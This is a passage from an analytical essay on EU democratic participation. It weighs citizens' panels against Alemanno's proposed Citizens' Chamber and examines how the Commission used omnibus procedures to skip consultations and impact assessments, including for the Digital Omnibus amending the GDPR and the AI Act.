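Petit and Oleart's wider objection, which would apply even to a well-run panel, is that selecting individuals by lottery leaves out the parties, trade unions and movements through which people usually press a demand. A union that objects to software monitoring its members can campaign against it, bargain over it and call a strike, whereas a panel of sixty strangers who reach the same view disbands after its last session. The emphasis on agreement also discourages participants from arguing about who gains and who loses. Petit and Oleart would keep deliberation but tie it to organisations that can carry a dispute into public life. They fear the opposite is happening, and count more than €25 million in EU research money for at least nine projects on deliberative democracy launched between 2023 and 2025.

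Alemanno's case for sortition starts from the unequal access he finds in Commission consultations. Choosing participants by lottery can avoid this problem, and the Belgian panel's young members, three of them under 18, are an example. Parties and unions do not speak for everyone either, so leaving decisions to them would not remove the inequality.

But a lottery only determines who sits on the panel. The companies that dominate consultations can return as expert speakers, as Renault did, and participants are then poorly placed to challenge them. To answer Petit and Oleart, Alemanno would need to combine his argument for random selection with an equally firm rule about who briefs the participants.

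Alemanno does not treat sortition as a substitute for organised action, and his design leaves room for European Citizens' Initiatives, which campaign groups often run. Democracy27's *Academic symposium* (2026) records that in October 2026 he urged citizens and civil society organisations to complain less about the EU and use their rights more, and pointed to wider access to the EU courts. Few people sue an EU institution without an organisation behind them. The Commission has also given organised groups a small role. For the panel on democratic resilience, it opened an online debate in May 2026 and invited civil society groups to hold local events that would feed into the discussion, but it still chose the panel's topic.

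### The panels beside Alemanno's design

Alemanno's design predates the Commission's own panels, so the comparison below is an inference from it, not his verdict on them.

| | Virtual worlds, 2023 | AI in Belgium, 2024 | Democratic resilience, 2026 | Alemanno's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the topic | The Commission | The Belgian presidency | The Commission | The Citizens' Chamber proposes; three EU institutions must agree |
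| When citizens enter | Three months before a Commission strategy | After the deal on the AI Act, before the strategic agenda | Ten months after the strategy it builds on | Before a proposal, with a possible recall during drafting and negotiation |
| Who must respond | No one, though the Commission held a feedback event | No one, though the ministry promised to pass the work on | No one, though the Commission has promised feedback in 2027 | Parliament, the Council and the Commission, separately and then jointly |
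| Who monitors | The Commission | No permanent body | The Commission | The Citizens' Chamber |

Alemanno's design would most change how the Commission replies to a panel's recommendations. After the virtual worlds panel, the Commission could cite the recommendations that suited its strategy and pass over the rest. Under his rules, it would have had to say what it intended to do about the recommendation that mentioned binding legislation, and a body of citizens could have followed up a year later, though the Commission could still have refused.

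Timing matters less than one might expect. The virtual worlds panel reported before the Commission published its strategy, roughly when Alemanno would want citizens to be heard, yet it had little effect. The Belgian panel shows the problem of arriving late more clearly, since its members spent three weekends discussing the risks of AI after the EU had already settled its main law on them.

When a Commission department offers a file it is working on as a panel topic, at least one group of officials has a use for the panel's answer. A topic from the Chamber might interest citizens more, but there might be no official ready to act on it. However, a department is unlikely to offer a policy it does not want to reopen.

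Alemanno's four conditions in the table cover topic, timing, reply and monitoring, but not who writes the briefing or chooses the experts, where Petit and Oleart found the clearest steering. A panel could meet all four and still hear from a one-sided list of speakers. The Chamber would be well placed to approve that list, provided its own members did not depend on the same organisers for advice.

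## Consultation rules and the dispute over omnibus changes to digital law

The Commission hears from the public mainly through consultations, which citizens' panels supplement. Alemanno earlier complained that companies dominate these consultations. Since November 2025 he has defended consultations because the Commission has begun to skip them.

### How the Commission is meant to prepare a law

Under its Better Regulation rules, the Commission should prepare an important proposal in four steps:

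1. It publishes a call for evidence, which outlines the plan and invites anyone to comment.
2. It holds an online public consultation for at least 12 weeks.
3. Its officials write an impact assessment, which studies the likely effects of the proposal and its alternatives.
4. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a quality-control body inside the Commission, reviews the assessment.

The Commission must carry out an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects and there is more than one way to act. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) explains that the 12-week consultation is compulsory only for proposals that have an impact assessment. Officials who are exempted from the assessment can therefore skip the consultation too. The rules allow exemptions for "political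 urgency" but do not define it. In such cases, the Commission should publish a shorter analytical document within three months of the proposal.

The AI Act went through the full procedure. According to the explanatory memorandum to the Commission's 2021 proposal, a consultation held between February and June 2020 drew 1,215 responses. Individuals sent 406 of them, companies and business associations 352, civil society groups and trade unions 160, and academic and research institutions 152. The Board rejected the first impact assessment and accepted a revised one three months later.

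Alrawi (2025), in *Regulating AI without the people*, argues that ordinary citizens and non-profit groups had little access to these consultations, while industry lobbies such as DigitalEurope shaped the wording of the law. His claim about access fits poorly with the figures, since individuals were the largest group of respondents, but he may still be right about influence because the figures only count responses. He also describes how Dutch tax authorities, relying on an algorithm, wrongly accused parents of benefit fraud, and argues that the people most exposed to such systems are missing from AI policymaking. The 406 individuals chose to respond, so they may have had little in common with those parents.

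### Alemanno's argument against the omnibuses

An omnibus is a single proposal that amends several existing laws at once. Alemanno set out his objection on 12 November 2025 in *The Omnibus Road to Constitutional Drift* (2025), an essay for Verfassungsblog. It runs as follows:

1. Article 11(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to consult broadly with the parties concerned.
2. The treaty principle of proportionality forbids EU laws to go further than their aims require. To respect it, lawmakers need adequate evidence of what a law will do.
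3. None of the omnibuses proposed in 2025 had a proper impact assessment or a full public consultation.
4. The Commission excused the first of them, Omnibus I on corporate sustainability, by saying that competitiveness was urgent and that the original laws had already had impact assessments. Those reasons would excuse almost any omnibus, so they create a standing exemption.
5. Omnibuses are becoming the normal way to make EU law, and account for more than half of the Commission's proposals for 2026.
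6. The Commission is therefore changing the EU's constitution in practice without amending the treaties. Alemanno calls this "constitutional drift".

Alemanno accepts that an omnibus is lawful in itself and can be a sensible way to tidy up legislation. He objects to using one to change policy while avoiding the usual checks.

His first premise is true but does not fully support his conclusion. The 12-week period, the questionnaire and the impact assessment come from the Commission's own rules, not from Article 11(3). A shorter consultation open to everyone might satisfy the treaty, but invitation-only meetings, mostly with companies, are much harder to describe as broad.

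The second premise relies on the Court of Justice's 2024 Mobility Package judgment on road haulage. In a comment below the essay on Verfassungsblog, Oliver Mader quotes a passage that limits it. Lawmakers may omit an impact assessment if they are in "a particular situation requiring that an impact assessment be dispensed with" and have enough information to judge whether the measure is proportionate. The Court enforced the second condition when it annulled a rule requiring lorries to return to their home base every eight weeks, because Parliament and the Council could not show they had enough information about it.

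Alemanno is persuasive on the first condition. Neither a reason that would fit nearly every omnibus nor a deadline the Commission has set itself describes a particular situation. The second condition is harder for him to argue, because lawmakers can get their information from any source. Parliament can commission its own studies, as it did for two proposals on migrant smuggling, and an old assessment may still be accurate. A court would have to examine each amendment separately. Alemanno does this briefly for Omnibus I. For example, he finds no sign that the Commission considered alternatives before narrowing companies' duty to check their suppliers so that it covers only direct suppliers.

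The conclusion about constitutional drift is partly a prediction, and later events have supported it. In *The Castle Method* (2026), also for Verfassungsblog, Alemanno reports that national leaders meeting at Alden Biesen castle in Belgium in February 2026 endorsed greater use of omnibuses. However, more frequent use does not make a lawful shortcut unlawful. Mader suggests that the Court might become stricter if omitting assessments became standard practice, but that would change its case law.

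### What the Ombudsman found

Thirteen days after Alemanno's essay appeared, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, published her findings on Omnibus I, the migrant-smuggling proposals and a 2024 proposal to relax environmental conditions for farmers. The Commission had called all of them urgent and prepared them without impact assessments.

She concluded that the Commission interpreted urgency so broadly that its leadership could apply it to anything, and pointed out that a political priority is not the same as an emergency. The only record of the exemption for Omnibus I was an email that gave no reason, and the Commission could show no written decision for the other cases. It had invited mainly industry representatives to its meetings on Omnibus I in February 2025 and could not explain how it chose them. It had consulted only the four main farming organisations on the farming proposal,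 and it published the evidence for that proposal seven months after the law had passed.

The Commission replied that the Better Regulation rules are internal guidance and do not bind it. The Ombudsman answered that when an authority publishes rules for itself, it creates an expectation that it will follow them and must give good reasons when it does not. She found that, together, the failings amounted to maladministration.

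The Ombudsman's findings support Alemanno's account of the procedure but do not settle his legal argument. She cannot annul a law, and she declined to judge whether the evidence behind the proposals was good enough. A court applying the Mobility Package test would have to decide that question.

In February 2026 the Commission promised to record and explain future exemptions and to reflect on "more transparent parameters" for urgency. It still maintained that it had acted for objective reasons in all three cases. Anjinho closed the inquiry on 23 June 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), she called the reply constructive but too general, and warned that urgent lawmaking could still become the norm. She also noted that the promise to record exemptions seemed to cover only requests from the Commission's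 departments, although in the cases she had examined the instruction came from the Commission's leadership.

### Alemanno's rules and the Commission's

While the inquiry was open, the Commission asked for views on revising the Better Regulation rules. Alemanno replied with a submission that, according to The Good Lobby (2026), more than 50 scholars supported. As Alemanno, in *Codifying Better Regulation*, summarises it, the revised rules should:

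- set objective, legally binding criteria for limiting consultation or omitting an impact assessment;
- require a substantive connection between the measures in an omnibus;
- apply stronger safeguards to omnibuses than to ordinary proposals;
- split an omnibus that combines technical simplification with a reversal of policy.

He takes the idea of a substantive connection from an agreement between the institutions, which already requires one when the Commission bundles delegated acts, the detailed rules it makes under powers that a law gives it. He argues that bundling changes to major laws needs a stronger justification than bundling minor rules. The comparison is imperfect, because Parliament and the Council vote on every omnibus and can amend or split it themselves. The rule about splitting would probably matter most, since it would let the Commission act quickly on urgent changes and make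 it take more time over the rest.

The Commission's reform plan of 28 April 2026 instead formalises two faster procedures, which Alemanno describes in *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026), also on Verfassungsblog.

| | Major proposal, normal procedure | Accelerated procedure | Special exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | New laws and substantial revisions | Urgency, including urgency arising from "political context" | Exceptional cases with an extremely short timetable |
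| Evidence | Full impact assessment | Impact assessment where feasible, if significant effects are likely | Analytical document within three months |
| Public input | 12-week consultation, or as little as six weeks after a call for evidence | Normally a call for evidence | The responsible commissioner may waive consultation |
| Regulatory Scrutiny Board | Formal opinion | Recommendations | The responsible commissioner may waive review |

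Alemanno objects most strongly to "political context" as a ground for urgency, because the Commission helps to create that context. He says this is the same self-generated urgency that the Ombudsman had found to be maladministration. That overstates her finding, which concerned several failings together, but in June she did call "political context" too vague. He also objects that the Board cannot review whether a proposal is really urgent. The groups that had complained to the Ombudsman also objected that the commissioner who grants exemptions is in charge of simplification, and so may have to rule on a proposal from their own portfolio.

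His third objection is to the shorter consultation, which the Commission justifies by saying that people are tired of being consulted twice on the same plan. He argues that a call for evidence cannot replace a consultation on the Commission's options, because it comes at the start, when the Commission has published little about them. He adds that the change would favour well-resourced organisations, which already dominate consultations.

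The plan also creates a category of "targeted initiatives", which adjust a law without significantly altering its objectives. These need only a lighter impact assessment, and the Commission decides which proposals qualify. When the Ombudsman closed her inquiry in June, the Commission had not yet turned the plan into revised rules.

### The case for speed

The Commission has better reasons for haste than Alemanno's essays suggest. Companies were about to come under the sustainability duties that Omnibus I would simplify, and a slow amendment would have left them preparing for requirements likely to change. The farming proposal responded to protests in several countries, some of them violent. Parliament and the Council passed it almost unchanged within two months, which the Commission took as confirmation that it had been right to hurry. Quick adoption shows that lawmakers agreed with the Commission,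 but not that they knew how the change would affect the environment.

In a comment on Verfassungsblog, an anonymous reader of *The Castle Method* argued that insisting on procedure in a system that already seems unresponsive helps the populists who want to destroy it. But consultation is a small part of the time it takes to make EU law. The AI Act took more than two and a half years to get from proposal to political agreement, while a standard consultation lasts 12 weeks.

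Unlike both sides, Saravakos (2026) argues in *Speed Over Substance* that the EU's main problem is badly made law, which faster procedures will not fix. He wrote for EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks that might be expected to welcome deregulation. Sentences in EU directives from 2022 to 2024 averaged 38.6 words, nearly twice the length that plain-language campaigners recommend. Only about 62% of the impact assessments for those directives described economic effects, and member states write fewer than half of all directives into national law on time.

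Saravakos wants stronger impact assessments, minimum standards for consultation and a Board whose judgements bind the Commission. Alemanno proposes much the same remedies, but Saravakos reaches them without the constitutional argument. His figures also complicate Alemanno's case, because they suggest that the full procedure often produces poor evidence. Restoring it would not be enough to give lawmakers the information the Court expects them to have.

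### How far the criticism fits the Digital Omnibus

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, a week after Alemanno's first essay. It consists of two proposals, one amending EU data, privacy and cybersecurity law, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the other amending the AI Act.

Alemanno's essay centres on sustainability law and mentions digital regulation only as one area that omnibuses would cover. In his 2026 writings, he lists digital rights among the subjects that the 2025 omnibuses affected and notes that the Commission's plan to review existing legislation extends to digital law. None of these pieces examines the digital proposals in detail, so what follows is mostly inferred from his general argument.

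The public had some opportunity to comment. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, answered a call for evidence on 14 October, five weeks before the proposals appeared. It complained that deadlines were very short and that "reality checks", meetings on how rules work in practice, were aimed at industry. It also objected that the call had already ruled out any negative effect on fundamental rights. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) describes the public consultation as limited and confirms that neither proposal had an impact assessment.

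The Commission justified the lack of an assessment by saying that the changes were targeted and technical, and "not prone to multiple policy options" that it could usefully compare. Urgency was not its main reason. Alemanno's April essay nevertheless groups digital rights with the omnibuses that went through "urgency procedures", so his criticism of urgency applies only in part. His later warning about "targeted initiatives" fits the digital package much better, because the Commission avoided an assessment by describing the changes as minor.

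That description is hard to accept for the data proposal. Under the GDPR, data about a person remain personal data even if a code replaces the name. The Commission proposed that such data should no longer count as personal for an organisation unlikely to be able to identify the person. The EU's data protection authorities said this was "going far beyond a technical amendment". The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) maintains that the change builds on a Court of Justice ruling of September 2025. But the member states have since chosen to keep the existing definition, so the Commission could have assessed at least one other option.

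Instead of an impact assessment, the Commission published a staff document estimating that the package would save businesses €5 billion and public administrations €1 billion by 2029. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, the Commission counted savings in this document but dismissed nearly every possible cost. One change to the AI Act would excuse companies from registering a system in a public database if they themselves judged it exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission estimated that this would save €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total, but did not estimate how much harder it would be for authorities to find systems that companies had wrongly declared exempt.

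Another change would let organisations refuse people's requests to see their own data if they consider the requests abusive. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study predicting that the data proposal will weaken employees' rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used such requests to defend their rights at work. In an analysis confined to savings, each refused request would count as a gain. Alemanno's argument about proportionality applies most strongly here, because lawmakers cannot weigh a loss of rights that nobody has described to them.

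The case for urgency was stronger for the AI proposal. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The amending law came into force only six days before that date. A 12-week consultation after November 2025 would probably have delayed it past the deadline, although the Commission could have started earlier. But only the postponement of the high-risk rules was urgent. The proposal also weakened companies' duty to ensure their staff understand AI, a change that could have waited. Under Alemanno's rule about splitting, the Commission could have fast-tracked the postponement and consulted properly on everything else.

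### Where the two proposals stand

The AI proposal is now law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved the text in June along with a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and policing, will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

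The data proposal is still under negotiation. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. That position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds standards for data in which names have been replaced by codes, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy and data protection alone, according to the campaign group noyb's *Ranking*. Parliament could still order its own impact assessment, as the Jacques Delors Centre recommended in March. In early 2027, more than a year after proposing changes to the EU's digital laws, the Commission plans to publish a "digital fitness check" of those laws' combined effect on businesses.
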